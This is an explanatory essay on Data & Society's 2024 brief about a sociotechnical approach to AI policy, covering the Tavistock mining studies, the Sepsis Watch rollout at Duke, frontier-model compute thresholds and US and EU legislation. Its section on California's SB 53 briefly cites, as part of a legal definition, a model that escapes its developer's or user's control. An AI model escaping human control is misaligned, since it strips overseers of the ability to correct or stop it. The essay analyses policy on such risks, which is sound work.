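# Data &amp; Society's 2024 brief "A Sociotechnical Approach to AI Policy"

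## What does the brief argue, and where does its central idea come from?

In May 2024 the research institute Data & Society published *A Sociotechnical Approach to AI Policy*, a twelve-page brief by staff members Brian J. Chen and Jacob Metcalf on how governments should understand artificial intelligence. Chen and Metcalf argue that AI's benefits and harms come from how the technology interacts with its social setting, so rules aimed at the technology alone will miss much of what goes wrong. They wrote for lawmakers and regulators, who were seeing the word "sociotechnical" more and more often in official documents.

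Data & Society is an independent nonprofit. The researcher danah boyd had the idea for it in 2013, and by 2022 it had a staff of about forty (Data & Society, 2022). In its *2025 Annual Report* (2026), the institute commits to evidence as the basis for governing technology, and also states that the "concentrated, profit-driven power of corporations and tech platforms" will not lead to a just future. Chen and Metcalf's brief reflects both positions, which sometimes conflict.

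Suppose a bank's website has a chat window where customers can ask why a payment failed. The *model* is the trained program that turns the typed question into a reply. The *AI system* is the model plus everything through which customers use it, including the chat window, the software that looks up the account, and the filters that block certain answers. People in the field call a general-purpose model a *frontier model* if it is among the most capable of its time. *Deployment* is when the bank makes the chatbot available to real customers. The *sociotechnical system* includes the AI system and also the call-centre staff who pick up the chats that go wrong, the bank's rules on refunds, the manager who closed the phone line to save money, and the customer who now has no other way to reach a person.

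### The argument

Chen and Metcalf argue that a technology's effects result from the interaction between its design and the society around it, and that neither explains them alone. A bank's chatbot, for example, may pass every test its engineers set and still leave customers without help because the bank no longer has a phone line.

Chen and Metcalf then argue that in current policy, regulators and technologists concentrate on technical fixes: tuning an algorithm until its outputs are fair, documenting the engineering, correcting the training data, and looking for vulnerabilities. They consider all of these necessary for safe AI but object to stopping there, because a regulator who examines only the technical system implies that responsibility is also limited to that system.

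The brief concludes that developers, deployers and regulators are responsible both for whether an AI system works and for how it fits into social life, reshapes it and sometimes harms it. On this view, a developer's responsibility continues after deployment, and lawmakers have to do more than shield innovation from regulation.

Helping to cause an outcome does not by itself make someone responsible for it, though. A road accident may have a dozen causes, yet courts hold only some of the people involved liable. To show that responsibility is shared because causation is, Chen and Metcalf would need another premise, perhaps that developers can foresee or change how buyers use their products. They don't state one, and they don't give a rule for dividing responsibility among the company that builds a model, the hospital that buys it and the agency that oversees them both.

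Chen and Metcalf argue that technology and society are "inextricable", and that any explanation of what a system does should include the social part. This is a stronger claim than what they call the truism that technology affects society, which treats the two as separate things that occasionally interact. Someone who accepts only the truism can first establish that a chatbot is good and then study its effects on customers. Chen and Metcalf would consider the first finding incomplete, because how well the chatbot performs depends partly on who uses it and what happens when it fails.

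Chen and Metcalf almost immediately soften their claim that the social and technical parts of a system are "inextricable." They grant that technical analysis can answer real questions, such as whether the code works and whether it runs reliably in the laboratory. In a footnote, they add that scholars of science and technology would call even a laboratory system sociotechnical. They agree, but still distinguish between systems before and after deployment because the distinction is useful for policy. That seems sensible, but it leaves them with the milder working thesis that people can study the parts separately as long as they don't treat the results as a forecast of what will happen in use.

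### What happened at the coal mine

Chen and Metcalf trace the word "sociotechnical" to the Tavistock Institute of Human Relations in London. In their telling, one of its earliest clients was the owner of a large coal mine. He had bought machines that could "shave enormous faces of coal off an open mine wall", but discontent and slowdowns among the workers were offsetting the gains. The researchers watched and interviewed the miners and learned that the men had worked in small, stable teams, paid by weight, which had given them pride and a social order that reached beyond the mine. The machines broke up these teams. The researchers concluded that restoring efficiency required treating the machinery and the miners' social structure as a single unit, a "socio-technical system".

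Chen and Metcalf cite Eric Trist, one of the researchers, for this history, but his account in *The evolution of socio-technical systems* (1981) is rather different.

Trist's account is set in 1949 at an underground colliery in South Yorkshire. The coal industry had just been nationalised, and no private owner appears in the account. The state-run National Coal Board had earlier asked the institute to compare a high-morale mine with a low-morale one, and this request may be the source of the client in the brief. Yet Trist reports that his team was not welcome at the coal face under the Board's auspices. The team gained access through Ken Bamforth, a former miner training at the institute, who had revisited his old colliery and returned with news.

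Bamforth had seen a solution already in use. Mechanisation had brought in "longwall" mining, in which large numbers of men worked a long face of coal, each with a single task, under supervision that had become coercive. In one new seam, the Haighmoor, better control of the roof had made shorter faces possible. The area general manager devised the technical scheme. The miners, with union support, proposed how to staff it, drawing on a practice from before mechanisation, when small groups ran the whole cycle of work themselves. Trist found high productivity, low absenteeism and few accidents there, while the conventional parts of the same pit had all the industry's usual troubles. The researchers had recognised a way to restore output that the miners had worked out themselves.

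The lesson Chen and Metcalf draw still holds after the correction, and a later Tavistock study in Durham supports it better than the story they tell. The team compared coal faces with similar conditions, equipment and personnel but different ways of organising work. Where groups of 40 to 50 men swapped jobs and shifts as they saw fit, output was 25 per cent higher and costs were lower. Accidents, sickness and absenteeism fell by half. This is a single matched comparison, and Trist was describing his own project, so the exact figure deserves some caution.

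Durham also fits an older and more modest idea than the brief's claim that the social and the technical are inextricable. In the older idea, they are distinct but have to be fitted together. A researcher can hold the equipment fixed and vary the organisation only if the two can be told apart. Trist treated the people and the equipment as two factors, and made economic performance and job satisfaction depend on the "goodness of fit" between them. Mumford (2006), in *The story of socio-technical design*, likewise gives the aim as the joint optimisation of two systems.

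The brief's story also ends differently from Trist's account, with the new concept helping the researchers and their clients repair some of the damage. In Trist's account, the regional Divisional Board refused to let the Haighmoor research continue and objected to any mention of the seam in the paper he and Bamforth published in 1951. Its members feared the shift in power that self-managing groups would bring. In the East Midlands, a similar scheme collapsed within a year or two. A new chairman ended the research, and the regional union negotiated special pay for the operators of new equipment, which broke up the groups. The Coal Board had other priorities, though it did not dispute the Durham results. Mumford adds that the union disliked group working because it conflicted with wage negotiations, which were based on the traditional jobs.

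People with the authority to ignore good evidence did so. Chen and Metcalf want policymakers to ask about power, and their own footnote contained a better example than the one they told. *The Sociotechnical Turn in AI Governance* (Mehrotra, De Winkel and colleagues, 2025), which cites the brief, also gives much the same mine-owner version.

### Bicycles and imagined futures

The stronger claim, that technology and society cannot be separated, owes more to science and technology studies, a field that examines research and invention as social activities. Its scholars later adopted the word "socio-technical" and dropped the hyphen. Chen and Metcalf explain that Data & Society's researchers also omit the hyphen because they mostly trained in that tradition.

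Their example from this field is the bicycle. In *The Social Construction of Facts and Artefacts*, Pinch and Bijker (1984) argue that there was no single best design for engineers to discover. The nineteenth-century high-wheeled bicycle was a sporting machine for young men "of means and nerve". Women were not supposed to ride it and rode tricycles instead. Different groups therefore saw different problems, and Pinch and Bijker hold that something is a problem only if it is one for some social group.

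The air tyre shows how such disagreements can end. Dunlop and its other promoters offered it as a cure for vibration. Most engineers thought it was a monstrosity, the public laughed at it, and sporting cyclists, who rode high-wheeled bicycles, denied that vibration was a problem. Then the tyre was fitted to a racing bicycle and outpaced every rival. Because racers cared about speed, the tyre won acceptance as a way to go faster, which its promoters had not been trying to achieve. Pinch and Bijker call this "closure by redefinition of problem".

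Chen and Metcalf stress the role of gender in the bicycle's history, and Pinch and Bijker do treat women cyclists as a separate group, whom manufacturers expected as customers. But the tyre also succeeded because it was faster, so the case supports an interplay of social and technical factors and doesn't justify neglecting the engineering. The method also has a known weakness. *The Social Construction of Mountain Bikes*, a later critique, argues that Pinch and Bijker cut a technology's development off from its wider social context and say too little about the groups their explanation relies on. That is a significant gap in policy, where a great deal depends on who counts as a relevant group.

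Sheila Jasanoff, a scholar of science policy, moved the discussion from devices to whole societies. In 2015 she defined "sociotechnical imaginaries" as "collectively held, institutionally stabilised, and publicly performed visions of desirable futures" (quoted by Hendricks, Karhunmaa and Delvenne in *Shaping the future*). Governments use these visions to justify spending on science, and scientific advances then strengthen their claim to be acting for the public good. Chen and Metcalf apply the idea to the United States, the European Union and China, each with its own picture of what AI is for and which harms policy should limit. Their focus on nations is closer to Jasanoff's first version, from 2009. *The Sociotechnical Imaginaries Project*, a website of Harvard's Program on Science, Technology and Society, also allows for other imaginaries, including those the public forms about the people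 who govern them.

### A word in loose use

The word "sociotechnical" had several meanings by the time it reached AI policy, and Chen and Metcalf complain that officials and companies seldom settle on one. The US standards agency NIST described AI systems as "inherently socio-technical" in January 2023. A year later the British government called for "sociotechnical infrastructure" to help it understand advanced AI. The White House's 2022 *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* left the term undefined, and Microsoft, Google and OpenAI have all applied it to some of their research. Other writers use it as the opposite of techno-solutionism, the belief that social problems have simple technical solutions. Chen and Metcalf most dislike its use by technologists who label a difficulty sociotechnical to put it outside the engineers' responsibilities.

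Mehrotra and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about academic writing. Their database search in October 2024 returned 1,525 articles. They find that some authors borrow the vocabulary to make a technical product look legitimate or compliant, while others are trying to change how engineers build and deploy systems, and a more critical group uses it to challenge the industry's assumptions and its distribution of power. The review was still under way and doesn't count the articles in each group, so it doesn't show which use is most common.

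Chen and Metcalf define the sociotechnical approach as "an empirical method to observe how technologies operate in a broader context". They insist that the term is not a synonym for "ethical", "good" or "woke", or a catch-all for whatever seems too hard.

The approach is partly empirical, since a researcher who watches nurses use a diagnostic tool can be surprised by what she finds. But no such observation could disprove the brief's thesis that a technology's real-world performance is "always a product" of technical and social forces. The thesis works as a rule about where to look. The brief's conclusion about responsibility is a moral one, which observation alone can't establish. The Tavistock tradition was more open about its values, and Mumford names humane work and democracy at work as the two most important.

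### The three questions

Chen and Metcalf condense the approach into three questions for policymakers. They offer these questions as starting points and put specific recommendations in a separate one-page companion.

An AI system can function perfectly and still fail when people use it, so Chen and Metcalf want officials to look at the staff, routines and institutions around it before they ask how advanced it is. Their example is a hospital program for detecting sepsis.

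*What is the problem this technology can actually solve?* Vendors have offered AI as a fix for crime, global warming, benefit fraud and many other problems. When a problem has political, economic or cultural causes, technology is at most one factor, and even accurate, statistically fair software may leave the problem unchanged or make it worse. Chen and Metcalf give the example of an app that tracks home-care workers. One possible answer to the question is that nobody should deploy the technology at all, a conclusion that a test of accuracy or fairness doesn't allow for.

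Under the question *What power inequalities are at play?*, Chen and Metcalf discuss the few firms that hold most of the capital and infrastructure, the influence of wealthy technologists over the debate on AI safety, and the automated systems that shape people's opportunities. They also count workers' ability to organise and resist as power. Their example for this question is the Kenyan workers who labelled abusive text for OpenAI. An investigator who asks the question in this form assumes, before looking at the evidence, that inequalities exist. That assumption is usually safe, because the firm that sells a system, the employer that buys it and the worker who has to use it seldom have an equal say.

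## Do the case studies support the argument?

The case studies support the argument only in part. Chen and Metcalf attach one case to each of their three questions, and each supports a rather different claim. At a hospital, staff did the work that made an AI system usable. In American home care, a government mandate for a tracking app made care workers' jobs harder. In Kenya, a safety measure for a language model moved a harm from its users to the people who labelled its data. Chen and Metcalf chose all three as illustrations and give no figures for how anyone fared with and without the technology. The cases therefore show that such things happen, but not how often.

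### From risk score to treatment

Sepsis is an extreme reaction to infection that can lead to organ failure. Doctors have no single agreed way to diagnose it, and experts who review the same records often disagree about who has it. In November 2018, Duke University Hospital in North Carolina began using an AI system called Sepsis Watch in its emergency department to find patients with sepsis earlier.

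*The Human Body is a Black Box* (Sendak, Futoma and colleagues, 2019) describes how a risk score leads to treatment. The model scores every adult patient's risk each hour, and patients who score above 60 per cent appear as red cards on a tablet. A separate check every five minutes shows patients who already meet the hospital's criteria for sepsis as black cards. A nurse from the rapid response team, which looks after deteriorating patients throughout the hospital, carries the tablet and phones the attending physician, the senior doctor responsible for the patient. The physician makes the diagnosis. If the patient is to be treated, the nurse follows the case on the tablet until staff have completed every recommended step.

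The nurse is there because Duke's previous warning software failed. It produced pop-ups more than 100 times a day for some patients, and staff cancelled 86 per cent of them. The new model also raised many false alarms. At the 60 per cent threshold, only about one in five flagged patients went on to develop sepsis, so someone had to sort through the alerts.

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish, then at Data & Society, studied the project for two years. She and Elizabeth Anne Watkins wrote it up in *Repairing Innovation* (2020), Chen and Metcalf's source. They use *repair work* to mean the human effort needed to make a new technology function in an existing workplace. According to Data & Society's summary of the report, nurses did most of this work, and much of it was diplomatic. They now had to phone senior doctors about possible diagnoses, although nurses and emergency physicians worked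 in different parts of the hospital and often had never met. One nurse remembered thinking, "Are you kidding me?", according to Hao (2023) in *How an AI tool for fighting hospital deaths actually worked*.

Sandhu, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Integrating a Machine Learning System Into Clinical Workflows*, interviewed eight of the nurses and seven of the physicians a few months after the launch. The nurses liked the tool and had worked out their own methods. They grouped several patients into one call, avoided shift changes, and mentioned something from the patient's record early on to show that they had read it. The physicians were less enthusiastic. One complained that ordering a blood culture reliably led to a call within the hour about an infection the physician had already considered. Others said the system had missed patients who ended up in intensive care.

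Chen and Metcalf leave out a finding from the interviews. The nurses who made the warnings acceptable to physicians also delayed some of them. They sometimes waited to call until more information had reached the record, although the model predicted well in a patient's first hour.

### What the designers had planned for

Chen and Metcalf's most pointed claim about Duke is that the designers "had not considered" that nurses and medical technicians would do most of the work of dealing with the program. They write that the designers had modelled the physicians' diagnostic skill and left out the labour that supports it.

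The development team's own account contradicts this. *Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care* (Sendak, Ratliff and colleagues, 2020) reports that clinicians chose the rapid response nurses as the users before anyone had written code, because frontline staff were tired of alerts. Interface designers met the nurses repeatedly, the team trained nurses in person, and the first user on launch day was a nurse who had helped design the system. Hao, who interviewed Elish, likewise writes that the nurses' role was clear from the early stages.

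The designers missed something narrower. They had not planned for nurses to read a patient's full record before each call, which the nurses started doing to answer the physician's questions. Some physicians also asked nurses to explain a score, and the nurses couldn't, because the model produces scores without explanations. In their 2019 paper, Sendak and colleagues concede that they had not planned for how complicated it would be to justify the model's output in clinical decisions.

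So the designers gave nurses the central role and underestimated what it would involve. This account is kinder to the designers than the brief's, and arguably better evidence for the brief's argument. The Duke team called Sepsis Watch a sociotechnical system and involved nurses from the design phase, yet some of the work became apparent only when people observed the system in use. The computing equipment was ordinary. In their 2020 paper, Sendak and colleagues name staff time as the largest resource the project needed, and put it at about 8,000 hours for the whole project, not counting students and other trainees.

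A development team has an interest in describing itself as considerate, so its account needs some discounting. But Elish co-wrote both papers, so it is hard to use her observations as an independent check on the developers' account, and *Repairing Innovation* is not an outsider's audit. The registration of Duke's clinical trial, as copied on trials.co's *Implementation and Evaluations of Sepsis Watch* (2018), lists Data & Society as a collaborator, although separate foundations paid for the institute's research. The interviews have a similar weakness, because four of the 15 clinicians had helped develop the system. Sandhu and colleagues, who all worked at Duke, say this could have tilted the findings in the system's favour.

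### A tracking app and a labelling contract

The second case is Electronic Visit Verification, which Congress mandated in 2016 for home health aides paid through Medicaid, the public insurance programme for Americans on low incomes. Chen and Metcalf say the aides must use an app that tracks their location and makes them log their activities. Vendors promised less wasted time, and many federal policymakers wanted less fraud.

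Chen and Metcalf take their findings from a 2021 report by their Data & Society colleague Alexandra Mateescu. Workers said the app was poorly designed and maintained, and they felt watched and sometimes treated as criminals. Much of an aide's work cannot be divided into discrete tasks. The software also seemed to be built for programmes with a central manager, so it was a poor fit for "self-directed" ones, in which the person receiving care directs the aide.

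Chen and Metcalf conclude from this that an app meant to improve the delivery of care had the opposite effect. Workers' testimony is good evidence that the app was a burden, but much weaker evidence about its effect on care. To judge that, we would want to know whether clients lost hours of help or aides left the job. Chen and Metcalf give no numbers on either, or on whether fraud fell.

They also give two diagnoses that point to different policies. One is that thin federal guidance let states adopt intrusive rules and designs, which Congress could fix with better guidance. The other is that surveillance was the wrong response to an underfunded care system, so no guidance would help and the mandate should be repealed. The complaints of the workers Mateescu studied fit either diagnosis.

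It is also unclear how much the case shows about AI. An app can record where someone is and what they ticked without containing a model. Chen and Metcalf don't call it AI, but they place it directly after a list of problems that vendors say AI will solve. Officials adopted a product before asking whether idle aides were the real problem, and that lesson about buying technology does apply to AI. But the case doesn't illustrate the difficulties that a model adds, such as a wrong prediction that nobody can explain. It suggests that "What is the problem this technology can actually solve?" is a good question to ask about any government software, not only AI.

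Chen and Metcalf take their third case from a July 2023 *Wall Street Journal* article about OpenAI's attempt to limit toxic output from its language model GPT-3. A tool that recognises abusive text needs examples that people have labelled, and OpenAI hired an outsourcing firm in Kenya to supply them. Poorly paid workers there went through material that included sexual abuse, violence and racist hate speech, some of it illegal under US law.

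In Chen and Metcalf's reading, the company used its legal and economic advantages to shift the harm from users to people nobody sees. That reading only makes sense if the filter worked. If it had failed, users would have kept seeing the material, and the workers' distress would have added to theirs. The case therefore supports the claim about responsibility, but not the claim that a system's performance depends on its social setting, because it doesn't show a technical fix failing at its own task. A regulator who tested only the model's outputs would have recorded an improvement without learning about the harm to the workers.

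Chen and Metcalf add that cleaning up datasets has "arguably intensified" technology firms' reliance on underpaid contract labour, but one contract cannot establish a trend. They also don't weigh the harm to the labellers against the harm to users, although a limited set of labelled examples can protect a very large number of people. They could reply that the users' gain does nothing for a worker in Kenya who had little power to refuse. But the remedies they favour, such as worker organising and enforcing labour law, would change the terms of the labelling work and leave the filter in place, so the technical fix and the social one don't compete in this case.

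### Did patients do better?

Of the three cases, the hospital is the most direct test of the brief's central idea, because patient survival is a measure of performance there. Chen and Metcalf assume that Sepsis Watch was effective when they attribute its effectiveness to the staff as well as the model.

The evidence for that was thin. The Duke Institute for Health Innovation's *2018 Impact Report* claims that compliance with the three-hour part of SEP-1, the federal list of treatment steps for sepsis, doubled after the launch. The institute must have used a different measure from the 2020 paper, in which 51 per cent of emergency patients with sepsis were already getting the three main steps in time before the launch, since doubling that would give more than 100 per cent. Compliance is also a poor stand-in for survival. Ford (2025), in *The Effect of Severe Sepsis and Septic Shock Management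 Bundle (SEP-1) Compliance*, reviewed 17 observational studies and found no moderate- or high-level evidence that compliance was associated with mortality.

Hospital managers told researchers that care had improved dramatically, and Hao expected trial results in 2021. Yet in January 2024, four months before the brief came out, Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues wrote in *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* that they knew of no published patient outcomes for Sepsis Watch.

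Even a good trial result would have left the main question open. According to the registration, as given in BiotechHunter's *Implementation and Evaluations of Sepsis Watch*, the trial tested the model, the dashboard and the response team together. According to Royer's (2020) summary of *Repairing Innovation*, Elish and Watkins wondered whether any improvement came from the nurses' calls, which kept sepsis in the physicians' minds, rather than from the app's alerts. If so, the hospital might have done as well with the calls and no model.

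Boussina and colleagues do report outcomes, for a different model, COMPOSER, which sends its alerts to nurses. They compared 6,217 patients with sepsis before and after its introduction at two emergency departments in San Diego. In the five months afterwards, 9.5 per cent died in hospital, compared with 11.4 per cent in a statistical forecast from the earlier data. The estimated reduction is therefore 1.9 percentage points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.3 to 3.5. Compliance with recommended treatment was 5.0 points higher than forecast. But the mortality estimate depends heavily on the forecast. Mortality before the launch was 10.3 per cent, so the observed fall was only 0.8 points, and the rest of the estimated reduction comes from the prediction that mortality would otherwise have risen.

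Antibiotics came sooner when the nurse answered the alert by promising to notify the physician immediately. For a typical 80-year-old man, the expected wait was 7.7 hours, compared with 14.5 hours if the nurse suspected no infection. The nurses may not have caused this difference, because they presumably called about the patients who seemed most likely to be infected, and those patients might have had antibiotics early anyway. Antibiotics came almost as soon when the nurse replied that treatment was already under way.

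This design cannot separate the model's effect from the workflow's. The model, the alert and the nurses' duty to respond were introduced together, after about six months of preparation that may have made staff more alert to sepsis. Neither department used the model or the nurses' response alone, and there was no comparison department in the same months. Mortality fell significantly at one hospital but not at the other, which could mean that the setting matters or could be chance, since each hospital supplied only part of five months' data.

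Tests of models alone have the opposite gap. Elish told Hao her training had taught her that developers can't build a tool in one place and simply roll it out in another. Valan, Prakash and colleagues (2025) tested part of that claim in *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation* by running the Sepsis Watch model on 205,005 past visits to four emergency departments in Ohio. They measured how often the model ranks a patient who develops sepsis above one who doesn't. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The model scored between 0.91 and 0.96, about as well as it had at Duke.

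That counts against the view that such a model works only where its developers built it. However, in an earlier version of the paper, *Evaluating the Portability of SepsisWatch*, the researchers set the threshold at each site so that one alert in five would be correct. The model then caught 76 per cent of cases at the largest department and 27 per cent at a small standalone one, which had the highest overall score. Several of the researchers worked at Duke or at Cohere Med, a company that had licensed the model. The study used old records, so no nurse phoned anyone and nobody's treatment changed. The model was also trained on records from 2014 and 2015, so the results don't show what current AI can do.

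The quality of the model still matters, whatever the staff do, because nurses cannot call about patients the software never shows them. Pew Charitable Trusts' *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Health Care—but Not Without Human Oversight* reports that, in one evaluation, an earlier sepsis model from the medical-records company Epic missed 67 per cent of the patients who developed the condition. Epic objected that the researchers had defined sepsis differently and had not adjusted the model to their own patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* later found that the updated model's accuracy varied considerably among four American health systems. In this case, ordinary technical testing was enough to show that the setting affected the model's accuracy.

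### The same model under different arrangements

Comparing more places does not solve the problem if the products differ as well. Three randomised trials of AI tutors from 2026 show why.

*Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone...* (Google DeepMind, June 2026) reports that eight weeks of teacher-led use of Google's Gemini tutor raised maths scores by 0.26 standard deviations, more than a year of typical progress. The stronger students gained most. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, August 2026) studied 18 middle schools in Tennessee that used the Khan Academy learning site with an AI tutor. Students seldom used the tutor, and the gains were small and similar to those the site produces without it. *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring...* (Liu and colleagues, October 2026) compared sections of the same courses under 30 instructors at an American university and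 found that access to a tutor lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations.

The Tennessee result fits the brief's point that a capable system achieves little if people don't use it. But the three trials don't establish that AI tutors work when a teacher leads, because they also differed in the tutor, the students' ages, and the measure of success, which could also explain the different results. Each trial gives good evidence about one product in one setting, but comparing them doesn't show how much of the difference was due to the setting.

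A study described in *organising new technologies* comes closer. Two hospitals adopted the same algorithm for detecting acute kidney injury. One sent its results straight to the wards, and the other sent them to specialist nurses who could spot diagnostic errors. The comparison holds the algorithm fixed, much as the Tavistock team held the equipment fixed in Durham, but the two hospitals will differ in other ways too.

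A trial could deal with that by assigning emergency departments at random to four arrangements:

| | No nurse calls | Nurse calls |
|---|---|---|
| **No model** | Usual care | A nurse phones about patients picked by ordinary warning signs |
| **Model** | The alert goes straight to the physician | A nurse phones about patients picked by the model |

The bottom row is essential because it compares the same model under two working arrangements. The top row shows the effect of the calls alone. If adding the model saves many lives where nurses call and hardly any where they don't, the benefit depends on the combination, as Chen and Metcalf believe. If it saves many lives in both columns, the model is useful under either arrangement. If the calls save lives but adding the model saves hardly any more in either column, Elish and Watkins's suspicion was right and the hospital could do without the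 model.

Researchers have already done something similar on a small scale. In *Effect of Automated Real-Time Feedback on Early-Sepsis Care*, software checked 3,269 patients for incomplete sepsis treatment, but only clinicians in one group received its reminders. In their 2020 paper, Sendak and colleagues also proposed a trial that would randomise whole sites, though it would compare sites with and without Sepsis Watch. They had decided against randomising patients within Duke, partly because a small group of intensively trained users could carry their habits into the care of the comparison patients.

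If about 8 per cent of patients with sepsis die, the full version of the trial would need roughly 23,000 of them to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a two-point difference between the model's effect on the death rate with nurse calls and its effect without them. Duke's emergency department had 1,377 such patients in six months of 2018, so the trial would need about eight departments of that size for a year, and more once the analysis allows for similarities among patients in the same department. Using the time to antibiotics as the outcome would probably require far fewer patients, but the researchers would then also have to count the people who received antibiotics and turned out not to have sepsis, which Boussina and colleagues did not do.

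## How does it differ from regulating frontier models?

Laws on frontier models require developers of the most capable models to test and report on them. A sociotechnical approach means starting from a place where people use AI, such as a hospital or a benefits office, and looking for what goes wrong there. Chen and Metcalf's brief says little about frontier-model laws and mentions catastrophic risk only in passing. Chen compares the two approaches more fully in an op-ed of 29 May 2024, *Why AI Policy Needs a Sociotechnical Perspective*.

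Chen was responding to a "roadmap" for AI legislation that Senate majority leader Chuck Schumer and three colleagues had announced two weeks earlier. The senators encouraged committees to consider rules based on "the capabilities of AI systems". Chen infers from nearby wording about computation and numbers of parameters that the senators meant technical specifications. They also recommended standard ways of testing for risk, including audits, bug bounties and red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses.

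Chen objects only to what this leaves out. He thinks the senators overlooked how AI interacts with working conditions, social relations and decision-making power. They wanted AI to improve health care but paid little attention to the health workers who would have to make it work. He would rather Congress help people harmed by employer surveillance and algorithmic management than worry about automation.

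Chen's argument depends on the claim that ordinary technologies can do the same harm as the most advanced ones. That is true when a benefit claim is wrongly refused, but much less obvious for expert help with a biological weapon, which he doesn't discuss. He also treats capability and computation as one target, though capability is what a model can do and computation is only a rough guide to it. Someone could think computation is a poor measure and still want the government to test what models can do.

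Lazar and Nelson had already made a bolder argument in *AI safety on whose terms?* (2023), that only a sociotechnical approach could limit the dangers of advanced AI, including potential ones. At the time, Britain was putting £100 million into a taskforce on advanced models, while large AI companies were cutting the teams that dealt with harms from existing products.

### Counting operations

Most laws on frontier models set a compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which legal duties apply. This is practical because a developer can estimate the amount before training starts.

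The usual estimate is:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the words or pieces of words it learns from. For each token, each parameter takes part in about two operations when the model makes a prediction and about four more when the training procedure works out how to correct it. For a model with 7 billion parameters and 2 trillion tokens of training text, the sum is:

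6 × (7 × 10^9) × (2 × 10^12) = 8.4 × 10^22 operations

That is about 1/1,200 of California's threshold of 10^26 operations. A model with 500 billion parameters would reach that threshold after training on about 33 trillion tokens.

Suppose a company uses the smaller model to rank job applicants or flag suspicious benefit claims, and it wrongly rejects thousands of people. A law with a threshold of 10^26 training operations would not apply to the model's developer. A fixed threshold can also be a poor guide to which models have dangerous capabilities. Critics of an earlier California bill, SB 1047, warned that its threshold could come to cover routine development while missing smaller models that had gained worrying capabilities through more efficient training (Carnegie Endowment, 2025).

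### What triggers a law, and what it then requires

Lowering the threshold would not help the rejected applicants much, because a law's trigger is separate from the duties it imposes. The table lists triggers and duties separately, using the European Commission's *General FAQ* on its AI Act and the text of California's SB 53 from AGORA, an online archive of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025).

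| Category | Trigger | Main duties on the developer |
|---|---|---|
| EU: general-purpose model | As a guide, more than 10^23 operations and the ability to generate language, or images or video from text | Document the model, inform companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy, summarise the training data |
| EU: general-purpose model with systemic risk | More than 10^25 operations, or designation by the Commission | In addition: evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, protect the model from theft |
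| California: frontier developer | More than 10^26 operations | Publish a report with each new frontier model, report critical safety incidents within 15 days |
| California: large frontier developer | In addition: more than $500 million in annual revenue | In addition: publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk, send the state summaries of risks from internal use |

The European triggers are more flexible. The 7-billion-parameter model falls just short of 10^23, but could still count as general-purpose if it performs a wide range of tasks competently. A company above 10^25 can argue that its model doesn't match the most advanced ones, and the Commission can designate a model below that level. The Commission set 2 August 2026 as the date it would start enforcing these duties with fines, though models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027. California uses a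 fixed number, but a state department must recommend each year, starting by 1 January 2027, whether to change the definitions.

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as the risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The incident must also involve a model that gives expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes its developer's or user's control. If the hiring tool ran on a model well above the law's 10^26 threshold, the model's developer would have to publish a good deal, but hardly any of it would concern the job applicants. So the law's definition of harm matters more to Chen's complaint than its threshold does. The EU AI Act defines systemic risk more broadly, to include effects on fundamental rights and society, and puts separate duties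 on organisations that use AI in sensitive areas such as hiring.

These laws are model-centric, meaning they select or judge AI by properties of the model, but their duties also concern organisations. Large developers in California must describe their internal governance, and members of the public can report safety incidents. In Europe, developers must explain a model's limits to the companies that build on it, information a hospital's supplier would need.

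### Congress and the states

New York and Illinois have followed California closely. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the Illinois law adds mandatory independent audits and takes effect on 1 January 2027. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus that developers should have to publish and follow safety plans. Congress has not settled on a federal version, and one of the main disputes is what would happen to state laws.

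In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft bill with definitions much like California's and penalties of up to $1 million a day. For three years, it would override state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, but not laws on their use or deployment, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Brad Carson, president of the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation, said it would turn the current floor for state legislation into a ceiling.

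The distinction between development and use suits the sociotechnical approach in one way, because states could still regulate hiring tools and benefits software. But some cases would be hard to classify. If a state required anyone selling a hiring tool to show that its training data doesn't disadvantage older applicants, it would be regulating development because of a harm that appears in use. Chen and Metcalf draw a similar line at deployment, but a court applying the draft would have to decide exactly where the line falls.

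Obernolte then proposed the FRONTIER Act on 23 July, with Trahan as a cosponsor. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), the bill would base duties on the developer's size and set national standards to avoid differing state rules.

Senators were meanwhile negotiating a stronger bill. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, relays a Reuters report that their draft would require developers to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks, let the government block the release of unsafe models, and override state AI laws. The senators had not published any text, so it was unclear how broad the override would be. By 29 September the talks had stalled and the committee was not going to act before the November election, according to Everett and Gold (2026) in *Bipartisan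 AI safety talks stall out in Senate*.

On 19 November, Targeted News Service carried Trahan's announcement of a summary of an updated FRONTIER Act, with the full text to follow. The same day, Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released an outline of a rival House proposal, the SAFE AI Act, which would require safety plans and incident reports and give the government emergency power to stop dangerous models. It would leave states free to go further, and Jacobs called it "a floor – not a ceiling" (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

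### Is safety a property of the model?

All these laws are based on the assumption that examining a model reveals something important about its danger. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor challenged that assumption in their March 2024 essay *AI safety is not a model property*, now on the website AI as Normal Technology.

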